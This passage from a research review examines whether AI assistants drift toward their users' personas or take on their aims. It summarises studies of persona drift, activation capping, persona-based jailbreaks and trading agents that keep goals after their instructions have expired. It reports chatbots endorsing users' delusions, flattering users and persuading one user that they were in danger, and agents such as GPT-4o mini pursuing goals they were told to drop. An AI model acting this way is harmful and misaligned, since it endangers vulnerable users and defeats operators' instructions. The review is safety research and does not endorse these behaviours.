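To measure drift inside a network, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters, including a consultant, a jester and a ghost. As each character, the model answered 240 questions under five different system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation. It also answered the questions as itself. The researchers averaged the activations over each set of answers, leaving out those in which the model had not taken on the character. If ā is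 the average for the model as itself and rᵢ is the average for character i, the Assistant Axis is

v = ā − (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ

A reply's position along v shows how far the model is speaking as its usual self. Steering the models away from the assistant end made them claim more often to be someone else. When steered strongly, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose, rather like the Immersive Simulation Mode that Danilov and colleagues found.

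The researchers then had three other models, Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. With each simulated user, they ran 100 conversations in each of four domains. The assistant drifted only slightly in coding and writing, but moved much further from its usual self in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened in all three models tested as the assistant, whichever model played the user.

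Lu and colleagues also found that a numerical summary of the meaning of a user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the assistant's position depends mainly on the latest message, not on where it was before. That would be hard to reconcile with an assistant that gradually becomes more like its user. However, the analysis pooled all four domains. A message about a software bug or a bereavement shows what kind of conversation it comes from, and that alone may be enough to predict the position fairly well. Repeating the analysis within one domain would show whether individual messages matter as much as they appear to.

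The assistant drifted most after users asked it to reflect on its own workings, demanded to know what its experience was like, disclosed emotional troubles, or requested a particular author's voice. It stayed close to its usual self when they asked for checklists, technical explanations or edits.

To stabilise the persona, the researchers used what they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

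Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activations h along the axis, with v scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. The formula changes the activations only if they fall below τ, in which case it moves them back up to τ. The researchers set τ near the assistant's typical position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that give the model a new persona, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

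They also replayed conversations that had gone wrong, with the user's messages unchanged. In one, a simulated user told Llama that they wanted to leave the world behind, and Llama originally endorsed the idea. With capping, it treated the message as a sign of serious distress. So capping movement along this one direction can change how the assistant responds to a vulnerable user.

But a single axis measures only distance from the usual persona, so it doesn't show whether the assistant moved *towards* the user. Many different characters have similar positions on it, such as an angel and a demon. The transcripts suggest that the assistant takes a role that complements the user's. When one simulated user withdrew from other people, Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever", speaking as a devoted companion rather than a lonely person.

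The researchers could use the five user backstories they wrote for each domain to test which way the assistant's replies move. They could have the model play each user, compute a direction for each one, and check whether the replies move closer to the user in the conversation than to the other four.

### Where conversations between models end up

When both speakers are models, researchers can compare how each model's replies develop with different partners. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had seven models debate each other and copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics. One speaker argued in favour and the other against, and each debate lasted 20 turns. The researchers turned every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

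When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved from a common starting point to a region characteristic of that model. The researchers compare these regions to attractors, the states that a physical system settles into from many starting points. They also describe an example that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with no human user to resemble. In at least 90% of these conversations, the copies moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols, which Anthropic called a "spiritual bliss" attractor state.

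To measure how partners affect each other, let s_A and s_B be the usual endpoints of models A and B when they talk to themselves, and let m_A be A's endpoint when it talks to B. The pull of B on A is

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A score of 0 means A did not move toward B, and 1 means it moved the full distance. Averages ranged from 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. On average, two partners finished 23.6% closer together than their usual endpoints are, but one pair finished 68% closer and another slightly further apart. Models also moved sideways, by about 0.8 times the distance between the two usual endpoints.

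These results fit neither a complete merger nor a fixed destination. But α can overstate how much a model moves towards its particular partner. Suppose all the usual endpoints were equally far apart, and every model moved to their average whenever it met a different model. Each model would then score exactly 0.5 with every partner, even though it hadn't moved towards any of them in particular. This can't fully explain the results, because the pairs didn't all finish in the same place, but it might account for part of the score.

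Changes in particular traits are better evidence. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and other models did so more when talking to it than when talking to copies of themselves. Models talking to Gemini Flash Lite, GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering. These changes depend on the partner, but they may be ordinary replies to what the partner has just said, such as returning a compliment, rather than a shift in the model's dispositions.

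The models filled in a questionnaire about the topic after each turn, and their opinions followed no single pattern. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to become more neutral whichever side they were on, some GPT models came to support what they were supposed to oppose, and Grok's opinions barely changed. If the models were being pulled towards their partner's opinion, their answers should have changed more consistently.

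### Characters that slip back to the default

Many studies of drift start with a character that researchers have assigned to the model. In an early study, Li and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-70B departed significantly from the persona in its system prompt within eight rounds of conversation with a copy of itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), they suspected that the network's attention to the system prompt weakens as the conversation lengthens. Weaker attention would explain why a model loses its assigned character, but not why it would take on its user's.

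Later work suggests that the model often returns to its default. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models' scores on a personality test moved away from their assigned characters' scores and towards the scores of the same model without a character, particularly in conversations about a task. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) followed conversations for 100 turns and found that cold personas grew warmer and sarcastic ones less hostile. The models may have been returning to their default or matching a friendly user. To tell which, researchers would also have to pair the cold persona with a cold user. Some measures capture the size of a change but not its direction. *SPASM* (2026), for instance, scores drift by how much a character's later answers differ from its first ones.

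These findings seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, who found that models moved away from the default. The topics of the conversations may explain the difference. Practical tasks suggest an ordinary assistant, while talk of trauma or machine consciousness suggests a different character. The underspecified-character account predicts movement in both directions without requiring that the user's own state carries over to the assistant.

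An informal experiment set system prompts against what the user's messages implied. The prompt might say that the user was a child, for example, while she asked about her pension. The conversations showed four patterns:

- The model followed the prompt and gave no sign of noticing the mismatch. Llama 3.3 70B did this.
- DeepSeek v4 Pro noted in its reasoning that a message was surprisingly complex, but went on treating the user as a beginner in English.
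- DeepSeek recognised that it was talking to an adult about household finances, but decided to keep explaining them in a child's terms.
- DeepSeek changed both its view of the user and its replies, mostly when her questions called for more or less expertise than the prompt implied.

DeepSeek completed only seven scenarios, and its written reasoning may not reflect how it produced its replies. Still, the third pattern is a useful example of a model that apparently represents its user correctly without changing its own manner in response. Even in the fourth pattern, the model only tailors its replies better to the user, and the user's traits don't carry over into its own.

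*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports a related failure in an AI agent on the chat service Discord. The agent reverted to its default identity when its persona was no longer in the system prompt, even though the persona remained in the conversation. A description of someone in the text is therefore not always enough to make a model speak as that person. This offers some reassurance that an assistant won't start speaking as the user, whose character also appears in the conversation and not normally in the system prompt.

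### Matching a user's words and politics

Assistants do adapt to the way their users write. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined ChatGPT conversations in eight languages, using the score

P(the reply has a feature | the message has it) − P(the reply has it)

In English, ChatGPT scored 0.21 for negations, meaning it was 21 percentage points more likely than usual to use one after the user had. Across all function words (such as pronouns, articles and prepositions), it averaged 0.068, about twice the users' score of 0.035. For common nouns, it scored 0.442, compared with 0.141 for users and 0.10 to 0.13 for people talking to each other. Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because an answer to a question about a city usually has to mention the city.

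The matching did not consistently strengthen as conversations went on. Blevins points out that steady matching could still make two speakers' language more similar overall, but there is no sign here that an assistant gets better at echoing its user the longer it represents her. The conversations had at most ten exchanges and used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results might differ for much longer conversations with newer models.

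Studies of sentence structure had similar results. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (2025) found that two models made increasingly similar grammatical choices as they talked. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) found that models' replies share more grammar with the preceding turn than people's do, but show no more "conditional reuse" than people's, meaning reuse that depends on the other speaker's choice of structure. Part of the overlap may therefore be grammar the models would have used anyway.

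Political views are more relevant to carry-over. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then gave models these histories and asked them for advice on personal disputes and explanations of political topics.

Some of the change did not depend on the particular user. On the personal disputes, Llama 4 Scout became 25% more agreeable when given a participant's history, but also 15% more agreeable when given an invented conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase, 45%, when given a short profile of the participant. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either a history or a profile.

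The political explanations did move towards the views of particular users. Participants rated, on a four-point scale, how well each explanation reflected their own views. Giving a model the conversation history raised this rating by about a quarter to half a point more when the model could accurately infer the participant's politics than when it could not. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of participants and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

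This is the best evidence in ordinary conversations of a pull towards the particular user. It also fits the separate-description account, since a model can tailor its answer to the user's politics without sharing them. Researchers could distinguish tailoring from a pull on the model itself by asking it to explain the same topic to somebody else, such as a class of schoolchildren. If the explanation still leaned towards the user's politics, the model would be doing more than tailoring.

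### Conversations in which delusions grow

In the most worrying cases, a user and a chatbot seem to lose touch with reality together. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Where they could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers checked a sample.

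Some of what the chatbots did looks like mirroring. They were 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of a user doing so. But they did not always follow the user. When one user brought articles and friends' accounts as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient, it dismissed them, then persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. A pull towards the user's doubts should have made the chatbot more receptive to the evidence.

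Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same project to estimate how long each speaker's delusional messages influence what comes next. In their statistical model, a message adds to the log-odds that a later message will endorse a delusion, by an amount that shrinks roughly as

β · exp(−λk)

where β is the strength of the influence, λ is how fast it fades, and k counts the turns of the speaker it affects. Effects of successive messages add up.

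| Source and target of influence | Strength, β | Turns until it halves | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's own earlier messages did most to keep it endorsing delusions. This fits the underspecified-character account, because each mystical reply makes it more likely that the character is a mystic. It could also fit carry-over, because an assistant that had taken on a user's belief would keep expressing it without further prompting, and the statistical model would count this as the chatbot's influence on itself. A conversation that stayed on one subject for many messages could produce the same pattern.

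The chatbots also endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, compared with 15.3% of users' messages. An assistant that was only moving towards its user shouldn't endorse delusions so much more often than the user does, though chatbots' messages may be longer and so have more room for an endorsement. Mehta and colleagues note that their labels describe what the chatbot wrote, not its internal state. The labels also don't record whether both speakers endorsed the same delusion, which matters for telling whether they converged.

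In one of Lu and colleagues' simulated conversations, Qwen drifted away from the assistant persona along the Assistant Axis as a user insisted that Qwen was conscious. By the time the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen was replying, "You're touching the edges of something real". Given the same user messages with activation capping, Qwen hedged its claims and did not encourage the delusion. Leaving the assistant persona therefore seems to contribute to delusional replies, whatever persona the model moves towards.

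*The Bleeding Mind* predicts a delusion in which the user and the chatbot believe that they are one being. Some documented cases come close. One of the 19 people believed they had "mind-to-mind communication" with a conscious chatbot, and another identified the chatbot with a mystical being from texts they had written together. Neither belief amounts to thinking that the user and the chatbot are one being.

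*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a forum essay based on a search through hundreds or more Reddit accounts, describes users who called themselves and their chatbot a "dyad" and signed posts jointly. The word "dyad" still implies two parties, and joint signatures don't show what the model represents about its user. The essay also reports that very different users ended up with similar chatbot personas, which wrote about spirals, recursion and awakening. This suggests that the chatbots moved towards a common persona rather than towards their users, but users also shared prompts designed to produce these personas, and a search for these themes would tend to find accounts that share them. Some personas rejected the spiral ideas, apparently because their users did, so users' views had some effect.

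*The Bleeding Mind* interprets a model's statement to its user that "there is no real boundary between us" as a true report of how the model simulates people. A simpler explanation is that the model is imitating mystical writing, which often says that all minds are one. Llama and Gemma produced mystical prose when researchers steered them away from the assistant persona, even though there was no deluded user to imitate. A claim of unity would be better evidence that the simulated user had leaked into the assistant if the model also confused the user's memories or opinions with its own.

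### Testing a model before and after it speaks as someone else

Psychologists have asked people to rate themselves, imagine a friend, and then rate themselves again. No published study appears to have asked a language model to describe its own character or values, speak as another person, and then describe itself again.

Several studies do part of this. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) compared models' answers to personality tests when they responded as themselves and when they played characters such as the Monkey King of Chinese legend, but did not test the models again after the role had ended. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) compared models' stated beliefs and choices of action before and after they had taken in more text. The text was either attempts to persuade the model or material it read for a task,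 and the model did not speak as someone else. According to Moore and colleagues, answers to a moral dilemma changed substantially after ten rounds of discussion.

*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) comes closest to testing this. GPT-4o wrote an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, and its own opinion of him then shifted substantially towards the essay's position. The shift was larger when the instructions let GPT-4o choose which essay to write. The paper interprets this as a sign of something like a human sense of self, because people also change their attitudes more to fit what they have freely chosen to do. The underspecified-character account gives a simpler explanation. Someone who chooses to praise Putin is more likely to like him than someone told to praise him, so the choice is stronger evidence about the character the model is writing. Either way, GPT-4o wrote the essay as itself, so no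 other person's views were involved.

Training on stories can change the assistant more permanently than a conversation can. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained models on stories in which different types of character had different odd habits, such as mentioning bees or crows when forbidden to do something. The assistant picked up habits most readily from helpful, polite characters like itself. When a system prompt made it sarcastic, sarcastic characters gained influence. People may also shift more towards those who are similar to them, though that finding has not replicated reliably. The assistant's changes in this study came from training rather than from a conversation.

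The missing experiment would be inexpensive to run. Several copies of a model would rate themselves on a list of traits, each write a few pages as a different person, and then rate themselves again as the assistant. Researchers could check whether each copy had moved more towards the person it played than towards the people the others played. Other copies would read the same pages without writing them, to measure the effect of the words alone. If writing as someone had an additional effect, researchers could then tell some copies that they had chosen the person and others that they had been assigned one. An effect that depended on this choice would support the character account, while one of the same size in both groups would be easier to explain as carry-over from the simulation.

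## Whether the assistant adopts a user's harmful aims

An assistant would be dangerous if it picked up a fraudster's aims, but merely odd if it picked up his politics or phrasing. Assistants sometimes help with harmful plans and can play convincing criminals when asked, but neither is the same as sharing the harmful aim.

### Helping, voicing and adopting

Suppose a user wants to sell worthless shares to pensioners. The assistant could help him by drafting a sales letter. It could voice a harmful character by speaking as a crooked broker in a scene he sets up. Or it could adopt his goal, which would mean trying to sell the shares even after he stopped asking.

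Researchers can show that an assistant has helped with a fraud just by judging whether its reply would be useful for committing it, but to show that the assistant has voiced a harmful character, they have to find the character's aims in the reply. A broker's boastful monologue, for example, could express those aims without containing anything a fraudster could use.

Showing that the assistant has adopted the user's goal takes much more evidence. The request and the role both have to end, and the assistant then needs a chance to pursue the old aim in a task that doesn't call for it. For example, once the scene is over, a second user might ask for advice about her savings. An assistant that had adopted the goal would steer her towards the shares more often than one that had spent just as long talking to an honest broker. This would count as carry-over only if it was caused by the network's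 representation of what the first user wanted, not just by the sales patter in the text.

Most jailbreak studies can't test whether a model adopts a user's harmful aims. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give an answer it would normally refuse. Researchers typically send one prompt, have a judge rate the reply, and count the harmful replies. The conversation ends there, so they can't see whether the model would keep a harmful goal after the request. Persona-based jailbreaks also assign the model a character, who usually isn't the user. In those cases, even a model that fully adopted the character's aims would not have got them by simulating the user.

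### Persona-based jailbreaks

In *Scalable and Transferable Black-Box Jailbreaks for Language Models via Persona Modulation*, Shah, Feuillade-Montixi and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write prompts that gave other models personas willing to comply with harmful requests. GPT-4 gave harmful replies 42.5% of the time with these personas, up from 0.23% without them.

Lu and colleagues tested 1,100 combinations of persona and question, covering 44 kinds of harm and drawn from a dataset by the same group, on the three open models they used to study persona drift. The models gave harmful replies to 65.3% to 88.5% of the combinations, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when given the questions alone. Activation capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%. If the two capped models started in the 65.3% to 88.5% range, between about a quarter and somewhat over a third of the attacks would still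 have succeeded.

Steering the models towards the assistant persona also made harmful replies less common. Refusals increased only slightly, and the models mostly gave harmless answers. For example, when Llama was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested boycotts instead of vandalism and cyberattacks.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave the models one of 275 roles and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models playing a demon gave harmful answers more often than models playing an angel, although both roles are about equally far from the assistant persona, so the models were partly answering as the character would. But the role still applied when the models got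 the harmful question, so this is evidence that they voiced a character, not that they adopted its aims.

Personas can also weaken a model's defences without having any harmful aims. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven fairly small, older open models system prompts based on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness. The models refused every plain harmful request, whichever persona they had. The researchers then tried three published jailbreaks, changing only the persona within each attack. One attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B rose from 2% to 58% with a conscientious persona. In another case, a persona cut the success rate from 54% to 2%. Llama-2-7B could hardly have taken a harmful aim from a character defined mainly by conscientiousness, so the persona must have interacted with the attack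 in some other way.

Role-play may lead a model to help with a harmful request without changing the model's aims. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) found that role-play could remove a model's refusal even though its activations over the request still largely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. This counts against the idea that role-play works by making a harmful request look harmless. It doesn't rule out that the model adopted the user's harmful aims, because a model with those aims would also recognise a harmful request.

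Newer commercial models are much harder to jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that single persuasive messages succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Claude Fable 5, 3.00% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.63% against Claude Fable 5.1. These attacks weren't specifically about personas, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those of Lu and colleagues.

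In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, Qwen played an information broker involved in insider trading and consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked some ordinary questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's activations moved back to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, even though the description of the broker was still in the conversation. This hints that a model's willingness to do harm in a role may not persist after the subject changes, but the evidence is a single conversation chosen as an illustration.

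The other result comes from *Split Personality Training* (2026), which trained a second, honest persona into a model to review the main persona's replies. In 30 jailbreak attempts aimed only at the main persona, the honest one never approved a harmful reply. Harmful behaviour by one character therefore need not spread to another that shares the same network and conversation. But an automated attacker that targeted the honest persona directly succeeded after about four attempts on average. The honest persona was also specially trained to review replies, and an ordinary assistant may not be so well separated from the characters it plays.

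### Who the model thinks is asking

These jailbreaks give the persona to the assistant, so changing what the model represents about the *user* is a more direct test of carry-over. Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Who's asking?* (2024) with Llama 2 13B, an early chat model. They had another model reword harmful requests to make them less blatant, then tested Llama on 100 of them. It answered, or showed it was willing to, 39% of the time.

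The researchers then computed directions in the activations for traits such as selfishness and altruism. Llama was more likely to answer when steered to represent the user as altruistic, curious or law-abiding, and less likely when steered to represent the user as selfish or unlawful. Subtracting the "selfish" direction raised the response rate the most, to 52%.

Written self-descriptions worked less well. Most antisocial descriptions made the model more cautious, but the only flattering ones that significantly increased its willingness to answer were those that described the user as curious. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think the model may treat users' claims about their own virtue as suspicious.

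These results make more sense if the model keeps a separate description of the user and uses it to judge the request, because a decent person is more likely to have an innocent reason for asking a suspicious question. If the assistant had adopted the user's aims, it should have been more willing to help with a crime when the user was a selfish lawbreaker than when the user was an altruist, which is the opposite of what happened.

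To see how the model interpreted the requests, the researchers fed the steered activations back into it and had it describe the user's motives. With selfishness subtracted, it gave innocent explanations. For example, it explained a request for misinformation about a current event as an interest in writing a "fictional study" to make readers think critically. The assistant had misjudged the user's intent rather than come to favour misinformation, and a model that makes this mistake can be very helpful to a criminal.

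The steering may also have affected refusal more directly. The "selfish" direction was very similar to a direction for refusing requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means the directions are the same. Subtracting one may therefore partly subtract the other. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because subtracting the refusal direction itself raised the response rate by only 7.7%. The researchers also built both directions from the model answering "yes" to questions, which makes them look more similar than their meanings alone would make them.

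Later experiments, described earlier in this report, point to the same conclusion. Holmov and colleagues edited the user's apparent intent, and Zhong and colleagues varied the user's identity.

### Goals that outlast their instructions

The best evidence on whether goals persist comes from agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a portfolio in a simulated stock market. In one set of experiments, they used the system prompt to give the agent the goal of minimising emissions, but instructed it to maximise profits until it reached a certain target. It was then supposed to sell the high-emission stocks and return to the original goal.

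Three of the four agents often failed to return fully to their original goal. They drifted more after longer profit-making phases, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost entirely to its original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. The agents were more likely to keep the old stocks than to buy new ones of the wrong kind.

At the end of runs that also included messages favouring profits, the researchers asked each agent what its goal was. GPT-4o mini stated a goal that conflicted with the original one in a large majority of these runs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did.

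GPT-4o mini kept pursuing an aim after the instruction to pursue it had expired, and described that aim as its own. This looks much like goal adoption, but the agent didn't need to represent anyone's mind to do it. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-making phase with a single repeated token of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings, drift increased with the number of these examples. They conclude that the agents mainly continue whatever pattern of behaviour is in the text. The evidence is only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

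Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated and extended these experiments with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (S − M) / T

where S is the amount invested in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the amount in stocks that suit the rival goal, and T is the total budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2.

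Both studies included a condition that comes close to testing whether an agent absorbs other people's aims. In it, stakeholders wrote to complain about the fund's direction but never told the agent to change its goal. In the first study, agents whose prompt simply asked them to maximise profits drifted far towards reducing emissions, scoring between 0.51 and 0.93 on that study's slightly different measure, which also runs from 0 to 1. Agents drifted much less when the prompt said that profit was their only goal. In the second study, which used an even more explicit prompt, the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps.

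The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. Menon and colleagues had them continue, for ten steps, a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from its assigned goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. In a simulated emergency room, where the task was to put patients in order, all the newer models except Qwen recovered well.

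In a further experiment, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt after 15 steps without pointing this out. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models and the reasoning version of Claude switched to the new one. This experiment is the clearest test of whether an aim persists after its instruction is removed, and the results varied by model.

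In each of these cases, the goal that persisted was one pursued in earlier *assistant* turns. A user who repeatedly persuaded an assistant to do something harmful might therefore make it more likely to continue, but because of its own earlier actions rather than because it had simulated the user. Researchers could test this by removing the assistant's harmful replies while keeping the user's explicit statement of the aim. The harmful behavior should persist if it came from simulating the user, but not if the assistant was continuing a pattern.

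Menon and colleagues also tested what happens when a user openly contradicts the system prompt. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini always followed the system prompt, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude consistently followed the user. The user's request remained in effect throughout, so the models that followed it were obeying the user rather than adopting the user's aims. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether a role-played aim persists after the role ends and a different user takes over.

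### When training changes the character

Training can give an assistant lasting harmful dispositions even when it has no user to simulate. The model described earlier, which turned malicious after learning to write insecure code, is an example of what Jan Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment in 2025. The training changes the network's weights, so the new disposition appears in later conversations with anyone.

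In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical characters, including Charles Darwin, who believed things we now know to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible "aether". A system prompt was enough to make Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time they asked. But a truth probe showed little change in how the model represented the character's false beliefs.

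The researchers then trained copies of the model in three ways. Some learned from 300 answers written in character, others had more intensive character training, and one learned to give bad medical advice. This last copy developed emergent misalignment, giving misaligned answers to unrelated open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%. The researchers measured how far false claims moved on the truth probe, using a scale where the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. They also challenged each model after it made a false claim, and checked whether it relied on such claims when answering other questions.

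| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Intensive character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The models trained only on in-character answers often withdrew a false claim but kept speaking as the character. The misaligned model backed down less often, and it defended false claims more often than true ones. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment changes the model's worldview.

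The table probably exaggerates the contrast. The 0.28 figure comes from the claims that moved most, which deny historical atrocities or endorse their perpetrators, whereas the figures for the character-trained models are averages over all their characters' false beliefs. Neutral claims hardly moved. Truth probes also measure something closer to belief than to aims, so a model could adopt a villain's goals without changing what it represents as true.

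According to Lu and colleagues, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed in 2025 that directions inside the network for traits such as sycophancy can be used to detect shifts in behaviour caused by training.

### Whether an actor can play a villain unchanged

If a model is like an actor, who can play a villain without becoming one, the harmful things it writes in a role are weak evidence of its own dispositions. Danilov and colleagues' finding that role-played personas retain features of the assistant supports this comparison, as does the finding that prompted characters barely change what a model represents as true.

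A model's own dispositions may also make it worse at playing some characters. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) told leading models that they were expert actors and had them play 800 characters from fiction. Another language model scored how well each performance fitted the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for good but flawed characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. When Claude Opus 4.1 played two scheming monarchs, it wrote a shouting match instead of a battle of wits. Yi and colleagues attribute such failures to safety training, which teaches models not to deceive or manipulate.

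They may be right, but scheming characters could simply be harder to write. The study didn't compare the models with human authors, and some of its results fit the explanation poorly. For example, models lost more points on average for heroes described as "loyal" than for villains described as "manipulative".

*ANIMASK* (2026) measured how much the underlying model contributes to a character's decisions in simulated stories. In roughly a quarter of decisions, the persona and the model without it favoured different actions. In those cases, the persona determined the choice 54% to 68% of the time with five of the models, and 36% of the time with Gemini. The underlying model therefore still has a good deal of influence, and may have more than these figures imply, because the researchers excluded characters whose personas had no clear effect.

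The comparison with actors is limited because a model's role-play can cause real harm. An actor playing a poisoner hands over a harmless prop, but a model playing a chemist may give the user instructions that work. An agent with access to a bank account can move real money while playing a thief. The harm is the same whether or not the model meant what it wrote.

This is a good reason to judge an assistant's safety by what it does in a role. It doesn't show that the assistant has acquired the villain's aims, because an assistant can be tricked into helping with harm without sharing the aim behind it. For a short performance with a clear ending, the present evidence favors the comparison to an actor.

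The comparison to an actor is less reassuring for long tasks. An actor playing Iago returns to his own life after the show, but an assistant has no separate life to return to within a conversation, and the experiments on goal drift suggest that its earlier actions affect its later ones. If an operator puts the role in the system prompt and never removes it, the assistant may never stop performing. It would then steal the same money whether it was only playing a thief or had become one.
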